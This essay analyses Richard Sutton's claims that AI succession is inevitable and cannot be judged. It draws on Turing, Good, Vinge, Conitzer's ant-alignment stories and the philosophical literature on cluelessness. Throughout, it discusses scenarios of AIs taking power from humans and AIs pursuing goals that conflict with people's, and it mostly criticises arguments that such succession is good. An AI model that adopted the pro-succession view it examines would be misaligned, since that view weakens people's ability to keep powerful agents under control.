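# Whether the consequences of creating highly intelligent agents can be judged in advance, and whether humans can choose the outcome

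## The two claims and where they come from

Computer scientists have wanted since the 1940s to build machines that learn from experience, and for nearly as long some of them have asked what would happen if they succeeded. One response is that people will come to understand intelligence and create agents more capable than themselves whatever anyone decides, so it makes little sense to ask beforehand whether that is good or bad. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the most prominent researcher with views of this kind. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward.

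The view combines two claims that are easily confused. The *judgement claim* holds that nobody can, or nobody need, judge in advance whether creating highly intelligent agents is good or bad. The *choice claim* holds that people and institutions lack the power to decide whether, when or in what form such agents arise. Sutton's statements since 2015 support neither claim as clearly as his reputation suggests.

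### The basic terms

Sutton defines *intelligence* as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, a definition he takes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In the slides for a 2015 talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, Sutton added that intelligence is a matter of degree, and in a later abstract (2023) he distinguished it from the ability to mimic people. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar definition, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. McCarthy's wording leaves open which goals the system has, so a machine that pursues cruel goals with great skill counts as highly intelligent. This matters for any argument that more intelligence will lead to a better world.

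An *agent* is a system that perceives, acts and adjusts its actions to reach goals over time. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes an agent that repeatedly sends actions to its environment and receives back an observation, which gives only partial information about the environment's state, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's ultimate goal is to maximize its total reward over time. It learns only from these actions, observations and rewards, and it keeps learning for as long as it runs.

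Sutton distinguished agents from tools in a May 2023 keynote in Edmonton, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*. He called ChatGPT a tool and said that tools have power only when a person uses them. He also said a tool cannot become an agent by accident, because making an agent takes a lot of work. The distinction has since become harder to draw, as companies now sell language models that carry out long tasks on their own.

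*Superintelligence* means an agent or system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its designers or humanity intend. Sutton doubts that alignment should always be the aim. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a 2023 conference in Toronto, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human objectives are best and asked who would have the authority to define them. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

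*Succession*, finally, means that most power and resources pass from present humans to AIs or AI-augmented humans. Sutton does not mean extinction, though the word can suggest it. In his talk "AI Succession", as Clark (2023) summarised it in *Import AI 340*, machines surpass people and become the main force driving progress, while humanity can arrange a comfortable retirement for itself if it manages the transition carefully.

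### Earlier versions of the idea

Alan Turing outlined the argument in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Supposing for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, he argued that they would before long outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Sutton likes to cite an earlier lecture, given in London in 1947, in which Turing said he wanted a machine that can learn from experience. Sutton cited it, for example, in a conversation with Mitchell in *Machine Learning*.

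In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the paper.

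The family language comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds, who would in time take over from their parents, and he looked forward to it. Sutton also compares AIs to children, and his 2015 slides include one of Moravec's charts of computing power per thousand dollars.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, came closest to asserting both claims. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He chose the word "singularity" because he thought existing models of the future would fail at that point. He also thought prevention was hopeless, because each advance in automation brings an advantage that competitors feel compelled to pursue. But he allowed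 that people, because they start the process, could set its initial conditions and so make it less harmful.

### What Sutton has said since 2015

Sutton's 2015 slides have a similar structure. He asked whether human-level AI, if it is possible, will eventually and inevitably happen. He began by answering "No", because people might destroy themselves first. Otherwise, he expected economic incentives to push towards it, with too much value at stake and too many independent actors for anyone to forbid or control it. He summed up with "Very probably, say 90%". The last part of the talk was about what he called the hard problem, sharing power with AIs that would not all be under human control. He wanted social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms "to ensure that this works out well", which implies that he thought people could influence the outcome and tell a good one from a bad one.

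The same slides contain his forecast of timing: a 25 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040, and 10 per cent never. His dates have hardly changed since. In 2022 he again gave about one in four by 2030, according to *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), a report by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). In 2025 he gave one in four within five years and one in two within fifteen, in an interview IBM published in Japanese as *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*. Keeping the same dates for ten years amounts to a change of view, because the one-in-four chance that first covered fifteen years now covered only five. In July 2026 he told an audience in Shanghai that artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth, might need another five, ten or even twenty years, according to Hu (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.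 Sutton called the first set of figures educated guesses, and the later ones are too. Such guesses can be wrong. On another 2015 slide, he extended a trend line to project that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

His view of the consequences has changed much more. Around 2017 he told the University of Alberta's magazine that it was very hard to say, "even in outline", how things would change once people understood intelligence, and that even what people want would be different. In the Alberta Plan of October 2022, he and his co-authors conceded that all the consequences are difficult to foresee and that every powerful technology can be abused. In the same sentence they said they were convinced that more far-sighted and complex intelligence "will overall be good for the world".

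Sutton made a weaker claim in his May 2023 keynote. He said that there would be no utopia and that good and bad things would still happen, "but mostly good things". He added that AI would not change that, though it might change which good and bad things happen. Taken literally, this means that the world is already mostly good and that AI will leave the balance about the same, not that AI will improve the world. His statement about technologically enhanced humans and then AIs as successors, which Turing Post quoted, is also modest. He said that succession "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

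By 2025 Sutton was no longer modest about these claims, at least in public talks. In May, at the same Edmonton conference, he called the development of human-like intelligence "inevitable", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. In a June lecture at the National University of Singapore, he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" and AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). A blogger, galtay, who attended his keynote at a reinforcement learning conference later that year, noted both claims there too, that superintelligent agents are coming and that they will be good for the world.

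In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-part argument that succession is inevitable and immediately added that the outcome could be good, less good or bad. He said people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good. He also called the present state of the world "pretty bad" and gave this as a reason to be open to change, which fits poorly with the 2023 keynote. Talking to Mitchell after the Turing Award, he said "I like to think this is all good", reasoning that the world gets better the more intelligence there is in it.

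Some of this variation surely comes from the reporting. Readers know the keynotes through reporters who picked out short phrases, such as "unalloyed good". The transcript of the interview with Patel deserves more weight as a guide to what Sutton thinks, because it records his own sentences, spoken to someone who pushed back. Still, the differences are too large to put down to reporting alone. An unalloyed good has no bad in it, but an outcome that people should try to make good could go wrong. A 90 per cent chance also falls short of inevitability, since Sutton gives 10 per cent to "never". In the abstract of an undated talk, *The future of AI*, he put it more cautiously, saying that AI "can be viewed as" the inevitable next big step, in which case people should embrace it.

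### What the judgement claim could mean

On one reading, *the consequences cannot be known*. They can be called good or bad, but nobody can see far enough ahead to say which they will be. Sutton's 2017 remarks lean this way, and so does the concession in the Alberta Plan. Such ignorance comes in degrees, and people who cannot foresee the details may still be able to judge whether the good will outweigh the bad. Nobody in 1500 could have listed what people would do with the printing press, but a reader of the time might still have had good grounds for expecting it to do more good than harm.

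So the Alberta Plan can consistently say that the consequences are hard to foresee and still be confident in the overall result. But it needs a reason for confidence that holds even when the details are unknown. "More intelligence makes the world better" would be such a reason, but McCarthy's definition does not support it, because it leaves the goals open. Sutton seems to rely on cooperation instead. In Singapore he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world", and said that he wanted a world in which AI sees it as the natural thing to do. In the same answer, however, he said that people who grow up where it is not rational to cooperate will not cooperate. If the same is true of AIs, a good result depends on humans making cooperation rational for them, which humans may or may not do. It is hard to see how anyone could call the result unalloyed before knowing whether they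 will.

A more radical reading is that no standard of good and bad applies, so even complete knowledge of the future would not settle whether it was good. None of Sutton's statements quoted here goes that far. Calling AI an unalloyed good means applying a standard in advance. A few of his remarks do point toward this reading. He said in 2017 that human goals will change, which leaves it unclear whether to judge the outcome by the old goals or the new ones. He also asked Patel whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on, and invited listeners to set aside the human point of view and take the universe's. But disagreement about values does not show that there are none, and Sutton still found something to be proud of from the universe's point of view.

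The judgement claim can also mean that *judging changes nothing*, because nobody can stop what is being judged, whether or not the verdict is correct. Clark placed Sutton near this attitude when he assigned him to the school that thinks AI inevitable, "so we might as well just get along with it". This reading depends on the choice claim and has no force if that claim is false. Even if the choice claim is true, judging can still change how people respond. Nobody decides whether an earthquake comes, but engineers who judge earthquakes to be bad put up different buildings. According to Amii's announcement of Sutton's April 2022 keynote, *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he would discuss accepting the change "and reacting appropriately". Working out which reaction is appropriate requires some view of what would be better or worse.

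### What the choice claim could mean

The claim "Humans do not get to decide" is incomplete because it leaves out what they do not decide, which could be at least four different things.

Sutton is firmest on *whether* highly intelligent agents ever arise. The choice claim is also easiest to defend on this question, because "eventually" sets no time limit. If a ban held for a century and then failed, the claim would still be true, though people who lived during that century might reasonably think they had made a real choice.

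Sutton's own career suggests that effort affects *when* highly intelligent agents arise. He has called the Alberta Plan "a direct run at this great prize" of understanding intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left Keen Technologies, the company of the programmer John Carmack, in July 2026 to found his own laboratory, Oak Lab. He would have little reason to pursue the prize so directly if its date were fixed. If more work brings the date nearer, less work should delay it, though the delay could be large or trivial. Sutton might reply that the falling price of computing sets the pace and that individual projects have little effect.

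He plainly thinks the question of *who* creates them is open. Openmind, the research institute he co-founded in 2023, gives away all its results so that, in his words, "No country can dominate and control this research output". In Singapore he urged his audience to resist calls for centralised control of AI, by which he means letters asking for a pause, limits on computing power and efforts to align AIs with people's goals. The appeal makes sense only if such control could succeed to some degree, so a strict believer in inevitability would have no need to make it.

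Sutton gives people the most say over *the form* in which highly intelligent agents arise. He distinguishes agents from tools and holds that agents come about only through deliberate work, which implies that someone decides to make them. He told IBM's interviewer that AIs brought up in trust and cooperation would learn to live alongside people, while treating them as adversaries risks producing systems that resist. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers. But he holds that power will eventually pass to the most intelligent agents whatever people choose, and the 2015 slides include the line that conventional humans will "inevitably" be less important.

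Someone who denied choice on all four counts would hold a strong form of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Sutton denies choice on the first count and on the final distribution of power. On the rest, he talks like someone promoting a plan, which implies that people can choose. According to Rifat, the 2023 Toronto panel at which Sutton spoke ended by agreeing that the path of technology often looks inevitable but that culture and individual decisions can matter.

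The word "humans" is also ambiguous, since it can mean individual people and institutions or all of them acting together. Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton in August 2024 for his podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, though the title may be Faggella's wording. Sutton made a related point to Patel, that most people have no influence on who controls the atom bombs or the nation states. That is true, but a small number of people do control the bombs, and they can make agreements with one another. Even if no single person, company or government can prevent something, all of them together might be able to. Sutton's 2015 phrase, "too many independent actors", gives a reason to think joint action would be difficult, but how difficult is an empirical question.

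### Holding one claim without the other

Whether an event is avoidable and whether it is good are separate questions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared an earlier Turing Award for his work on neural networks, comes close to accepting the choice claim while rejecting the judgement claim. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* describes a public talk where he guessed that AIs will take over and that humanity is probably a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence. He added that he hoped he was wrong. His forecast is close to Sutton's but, unlike Sutton, he considers the outcome bad.

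The reverse combination is just as consistent. A legislator might believe that nobody can tell whether superintelligent agents would make the world better or worse, and also that states could stop companies from building them. She would then have a decision to make but no good way to make it. If she knew little enough about the consequences, she could choose what to do but could hardly choose the outcome. This is one way the two claims are connected, since choosing a form for AI is worth little to someone who cannot tell what the different forms would lead to.

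Vinge came close to holding both claims. Russell and his co-authors reject both. They propose research to maximise AI's benefit to society, and the proposal assumes that people can tell benefit from harm in advance and that their choice of research affects which they get.

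## Whether understanding intelligence can lie outside good and bad

On the most radical reading of the judgement claim, no standard of good and bad applies to understanding intelligence or creating intelligent agents. This goes well beyond uncertainty about the future. A doctor who cannot tell whether a new drug will help her patient still has a standard for what counts as helping.

People drawn to the view that understanding intelligence can lie outside good and bad tend to give one of four reasons: knowledge is neutral, the event is too big for human standards, those standards will change, or nobody has the authority to apply them.

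### Neutral knowledge

On one view, facts do no harm by being true, and good and bad come in only when somebody uses them. For example, neutrons split uranium nuclei before any physicist knew it. Sutton reasoned this way in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. He agreed that it is dangerous for people to believe what chatbots tell them, but he said this is "not really a problem with the technology" and blamed it on gullible people.

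J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the best-known statement of the scientist's position in a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His audience were colleagues who had built the atomic bomb there under his direction. He listed the reasons people had given for working on it, including fear that the enemy would get there first, curiosity, a sense of adventure and the view that the world ought to know what was possible. He thought the deeper reason was that the work was an "organic necessity". A scientist, he said, believes that "it is good to find out how the world works", and good to give mankind the greatest possible power to control the world according to its own lights and values.

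Oppenheimer was still making a value judgement, and a contestable one, when he said that knowledge is good. He also said that scientists must be willing to take the consequences of spreading it. In the same speech he called for a joint international commission on atomic energy and proposed that nobody make bombs. His argument assumes that scientists supply the power and mankind supplies the values that direct it. This assumption makes some sense for a bomb, which has no aims, but less for an agent with goals of its own.

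Few historians of technology accept that technology is simply neutral. In a 1985 address to the Society for the History of Technology, Melvin Kranzberg stated his first law, that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He meant that technologies have effects well beyond what their makers intended, and that the same technology has different effects in different places. For example, Western countries restricted the insecticide DDT because it harmed wildlife, while India kept using it because it saved huge numbers of people from malaria. DDT can still be judged good or bad, but the judgment is harder to reach because it depends on where DDT is used and whom it affects.

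The political theorist Langdon Winner went further in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980). He discussed the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It was expensive and suited only large farms. By Winner's account, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and tens of thousands of farm jobs disappeared. He did not think anyone had plotted this. The researchers wanted a machine that picked tomatoes, and their choice of machine helped determine who would prosper. The harvester case does not depend on anyone's secret motives, unlike Winner's most famous example, the low bridges that Robert Moses supposedly built on Long Island to keep buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beach. Later scholars have disputed the bridge example.

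Sutton does not keep to neutrality either. In the same interview he said he would not work on military AI and that "we shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI." If only the use of a thing could be good or bad, there would be nothing wrong with making it. A defender of neutrality could reply that such systems have only one likely use, but that reply implies that people who build things, including agents, have to consider the likely uses first.

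Understanding intelligence may be pure science, whatever becomes of the agents, but Sutton ties it closely to creating them. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford in March 2023, he quoted Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand". According to Amii, his 2022 keynote described the prize as understanding intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". If understanding intelligence requires creating it, then gaining that knowledge involves an act that people can judge as good or bad.

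Understanding intelligence probably doesn't require creating it, at least not in superhuman form. Astronomers understand stars fairly well without having made one. Sutton told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, researchers could gain most of that understanding from agents much less capable than people, and they would need other reasons to build more capable ones.

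Anyone who builds an artificial agent also has to choose what to reward it for, or leave that choice to another system, because the theory of learning does not determine it. Sutton told Patel that the reward function, the rule that fixes what an agent gets reward for, is "arbitrary". A chess program might get reward for winning, while a squirrel's reward might have to do with nuts. Building an agent therefore puts new goals into the world, which working out the theory alone does not, and it makes sense to ask whether those goals are good.

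### The four ages of the universe

Sutton also appeals to scale. In the interview with Patel, he divided the history of the universe into four stages. First there was dust, which formed stars. The stars made planets, and planets can give rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents have children without understanding intelligence. The fourth stage, now beginning, is that of designed entities. Their designers understand how they work and so can change them in new ways and at new speeds. AIs may go on to design other AIs, until design replaces replication. Sutton thinks people should be proud of bringing this about.

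The scheme is only a loose account of natural history. Cosmic dust, for instance, comes from earlier stars, so it cannot have come first. Today's AI systems also fit poorly under "design", because engineers train them and understand little of how they work inside. Patel worried about giving power to "entities we don't fully understand", and Sutton himself had complained earlier in the interview that nobody really knows what information large language models have taken in. He hopes research will bring about an age of minds that their makers understand.

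Even if the scheme is right and something enormous is happening, it does not follow that nobody may judge it. People usually judge an event more carefully the bigger it is. Nobody was there to judge the arrival of the stars, but billions of people are alive now and have a great deal to lose.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter, adds AI to the eight major transitions that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed in 1995, which include the origins of complex cells, sexual reproduction and human language. In each, smaller units join into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it, they divide the labour between them, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Older forms of life often survive these transitions. Bacteria still live alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside ants. Accepting that AI is a transition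 of this size therefore doesn't settle what will happen to those who are already here. *Evolutionary Transition* raises this question too, including whether there will be winners and losers and whether humanity will survive.

Sutton's phrase "the point of view of the universe" goes back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Sidgwick wrote that, from this point of view, the good of any one individual is no more important than the good of any other. He inferred that a rational person should aim at good in general and not just at her own. So for Sidgwick the phrase stood for a demanding standard of value. It gives humans no special privilege, which Sutton would welcome, but it still counts every human's good. Someone who adopted it would want to know whether the new agents have experiences at all, whether those experiences are worth having, and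 what happened to people along the way.

In *Martin Rees*, an episode of The Trajectory, Faggella presents the British cosmologist Martin Rees as seeing humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that build their own successors. Rees thinks people should step aside for these minds if they are conscious, but some successors might not be conscious.

Sutton's theory of intelligence supports the claim that the universe has no point of view. He told Patel that without a goal there is "no sense of right or wrong or better or worse", and the universe, so far as anyone knows, has no goal. If it has none, it cannot prefer the fourth age to the first, and nobody can adopt its point of view in order to feel proud. Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice" (2006) that if there is no cosmic point of view, human life cannot be unimportant from it. The only points of view left belong to beings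 that care about something, including people.

Saying that evolution leads to succession does not justify it either. In *Evolution and Ethics*, an 1893 lecture at Oxford, T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most combative defender, noted that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. The thief and the murderer, he said, follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. Evolution might explain how people came to have good and evil tendencies, but it gives them no new reason to prefer the good ones. Huxley also claimed that societies improve by fighting against the struggle for existence, but his argument does not depend on that claim. The same argument implies that the course of evolution cannot show that succession is bad.

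### Values that will change

Sutton said in the 2022 keynote that understanding intelligence will change people's "sense of life and death" and the goals they set for themselves and their societies. If so, people today would be judging the future by values that those who live in it may not share, and their judgments could be a poor guide to whether life then will be good.

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines a version of this problem for individual lives in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using choices such as having a first child or, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Such an experience teaches a person what it is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and changes what she cares about most. In standard decision theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total. Paul argues that a person who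 wants to choose by what her future life would be like cannot assign these values, because she does not know what the outcomes would be like for her. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether her present or later preferences should count. Meeting vampires who are all delighted with their lives would not settle the matter, because becoming vampires may have caused them to feel that way.

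Paul suggests basing such choices on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become, though she does not conclude that the choices lie beyond good and bad. Sutton made a somewhat similar appeal when he wrote, for a talk at UCLA in February 2026, that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". A sense of adventure is a reason for someone choosing for herself, but a laboratory that created a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, including people who have no wish to find out what would follow. In Paul's cases, the person who later approves of the choice is also the person who made it. After a succession, many of those who approved might be other beings, and their approval would not help the people who had lost by it.

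Values change, and today's may be mistaken. People who once accepted slavery were wrong. But we can say so only if there is a standard by which the later view is better. Without such a standard, nobody could call abolition an improvement or look forward to wiser values in the future.

A related argument is that people lack the concepts they would need to judge the outcome. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, as ants understand them. The story is a series of memoirs by these humans, each written under a different form of alignment. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they farm anteaters across much of the land and drop them next to colonies in order to spear them. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is, even once the farms exist.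 In another, the humans can act only in ways that ants would recognise. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they cannot develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they knew what humans know, and so engineers send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that people may be unable to give sensible instructions to an AI that is as far beyond them as they are beyond ants, because it will have options that do not fit human concepts. He allows that AI might never get so far ahead, in which case people could still follow its decisions with effort and help. But his stories do not show that good and bad no longer apply. The fungus is bad for the ants whether or not they understand disease, and the anteater farms are a travesty of what they wanted. The ants'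 problem is that they cannot foresee or describe these outcomes.

The council has a harder problem, because Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what ants would want in such cases. An ant that could understand the options would have to be different from what it is. This partly supports the radical reading, since for some strange enough futures, present human values may not determine whether the future is good or bad. This doesn't apply to any future in which people die or suffer in ways they understand.

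Conitzer also discusses moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, he suggests, people may feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, which would be more likely than humans to work out what is right. But he wonders whether they would accept the answer if it were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. If moral realism is false, he expects people to feel less comfortable, because there would be no true notion of right and wrong to guide the AI. The idea that there is no moral standard therefore offers little comfort, since it removes one reason to hope that greater intelligence brings better goals. That hope is doubtful on other grounds too.

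### "Who are we to decide?"

Sutton asked Patel how much control "a particular species on a particular planet" should have over the future. He warned against feeling entitled to a good future just because humans were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since people who want different futures will then come into conflict. He would rather people worked on things closer to home, such as their own lives and families.

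Much of this is reasonable, but people can be modest about their values and still hold them. A modest person thinks she might be wrong, so she consults others and avoids steps she cannot take back. This modesty ought to restrain the people who build powerful agents at least as much as the people who want to stop them. Anyone who creates a successor and releases it has made a decision about the future for everyone else. If nobody deliberately chooses the goals of powerful agents, market competition or accidents of training will determine them, and there is no reason to expect the result to reflect more modesty.

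Sutton combines this modesty with firm values. According to Rifat, he argued at the 2023 conference in Toronto that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point". He is right that it is important, and succession could easily be involuntary. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the optimistic visions of life after human-level AI leave little room for human self-determination. If she is right, people who share Sutton's concern for voluntary change have a reason to reject some of the futures that optimists recommend.

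Patel argued to Sutton that even if AIs counted as humanity's offspring, kinship was not enough reason to welcome them as successors. The Nazis were human, he said, yet people would be very worried about handing over power if they learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied, in part, that a lot depends on how one feels about change. Patel pointed out that the kind of change matters too. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and a Russian in the 1900s who thought the tsar was making a mess of things would still have needed to ask which kind was on offer.

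Patel then compared AIs to children. He said that parents should not plan for their son to be president, but they can give him good values in case he ends up with power. When Sutton asked about universal values, Patel doubted that any exist, but said that parents without an agreed theory of morality still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton more or less accepted this. He had already told IBM's interviewer that AIs can pick up kindness and fairness as children do.

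Patel's Nazi example is enough to refute the radical reading. That reading covers all possible successors, so it is false if even one would clearly be worse than another. But the example is no help in ranking the many possible successors people would disagree about, because almost everyone judges the Nazi case alike.

### What is left of the radical reading

Some weaker claims still hold. The mathematics of learning is neither good nor bad, though a decision to pursue or publish it may be. Human interests are not the only ones that count. Some futures may be so strange that human values can't be used to judge them. No single person or company has the authority to impose its judgment on everyone else.

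None of these claims makes it consistent to say that no standard applies and still call the outcome good, let alone an "unalloyed good". In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton sensibly applied a more ordinary standard, the outcome's effect on humans. He said it was hard to imagine exactly what would happen if his new company succeeded. But when an interviewer suggested that humans would become irrelevant, he disagreed and predicted that the world would become more exciting and interesting for them.

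Sutton told Patel that whether to celebrate AIs or be horrified by them "feels to me like a choice", and that he encourages people to think positively. Someone who calls succession good may, then, be expressing an attitude and recommending it to others rather than stating a fact. Some philosophers, known as expressivists, think all moral language works this way, and their position is consistent. But if pride and horror are both simply choices, the people who choose horror have made no mistake, and Sutton had no grounds for telling BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line". Expressivists do think people can argue about attitudes, by pointing to what a thing is like and what it will lead to. To show that the doomers' concerns are overblown, as he also told BetaKit, Sutton would have to argue about what is likely to happen and how bad it would be.

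## How far distant consequences can be weighed before acting

The remaining reading of the judgement claim is that the consequences cannot be known. Philosophers have worried about a general version of this problem for more than a century, mostly without AI in mind. They call it *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate grounds for saying which of two acts has the better total consequences.

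### Lenman's argument

James Lenman gave the best-known statement of the problem in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who has killed everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by all its consequences, sparing her may have been a disaster. But if he had killed her, other people would have lived in place of her descendants, and nobody can know what they would have done.

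Lenman's target is *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument in nine steps, which come to this:

1. Some acts affect which people come to exist, and the effects of these acts spread so widely that nobody can trace them.
2. Many of the most important acts are like this, and a great many trivial acts help to cause others that are.
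3. So the consequences that people can foresee are a drop in the ocean of the consequences their acts actually have.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.
6. Starting the Holocaust also affected which people came to exist, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
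7. But it is perfectly clear that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

The first two premises are hard to deny. If a couple's evening is delayed by a few seconds, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg, and they will have a different child. Creating superintelligence would change the lives of nearly everyone, so it would affect who exists in every later generation.

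Many consequentialists reject the fourth premise, saying that people should do what has the best consequences *in expectation*, given what they know when they act. Lenman thinks the problem remains, because the reason for following such a rule would have to be that it produces the best results, and nobody can know that either. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that the rule may not need this defence, since it may simply describe what people morally ought to do. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks the foundations of judging acts by their actual consequences are dubious whether or not anyone is clueless about those consequences.

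Lenman's argument can support the judgement claim only without its last step, where he thinks people plainly can judge enormous acts and do so without adding up all the consequences. For example, a company that exposes people to a serious danger without asking them may wrong them whatever happens in the year 3000.

Unknown consequences also do not make the known ones less important. A human life is no less valuable because other lives may be at stake in ways we cannot see. A reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, makes a similar point about expected value, arguing that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary verdicts. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about the external world troubles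 people who believe there is one.

### Simple and complex cases

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), agrees with Lenman about actual consequences. She points out that the problem extends beyond consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She also argues that the unforeseen effects of an act do not cancel out in the long run. If someone tosses a coin and steps left or right each time, the steps partly cancel, but their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses it is about 80 steps. Similarly, the unforeseen effects of a small kindness will probably add up to something much larger than the kindness.

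Unforeseeable effects do cancel in expectation in what Greaves calls *simple* cases. Helping an old lady across the road might lead, through some chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either is more likely to do so. These possibilities therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, which depends only on the foreseeable effects.

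This reasoning relies on a *principle of indifference*, that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when their evidence does not favour any of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half, but if they are ten colours including red, it is one tenth. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, even if nobody has worked out exactly which, because medical statistics and everyday reasoning about coins both depend on it. Greaves thinks the old lady example is a clear case for using it, because its two stories are mirror images.

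For Greaves, a choice between two acts is *complex* when there are reasons to think the unforeseeable consequences of one will tend to be much better, reasons to think the same of the other, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which is clearly good, but they also affect the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments rest on different kinds of evidence rather than mirroring each other, and no principle of indifference requires them to balance.

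Creating superintelligence has some effects of the simple kind, such as who happens to meet whom, and these can be ignored. But the considerations people argue about make it a complex case. Very capable agents might cure diseases and make everyone richer. They might also pursue goals that conflict with people's, and be good at achieving them. Estimating the benefits requires knowing what holds medicine and the economy back, and estimating the danger requires knowing how training shapes an agent's goals. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that even the earlier question of whether AI will transform society at all is mainly a philosophical dispute, in which people disagree more about how technology develops and how far ahead anyone can predict it than about the machines themselves. If so, better technical data will help settle the question less than one might hope.

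AI is a complex case, but that doesn't put it beyond judgement. Greaves thinks such cases are everywhere, from a government's decision to go to war or raise taxes to a person's decision to have children or give up caffeine. People manage to make these decisions, and she says something would seem to be wrong with anyone who was paralysed by all of them. She leaves open how deep the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is worse than she believes. If that is right, the problem affects ordinary decisions too, so AI is still not a special case.

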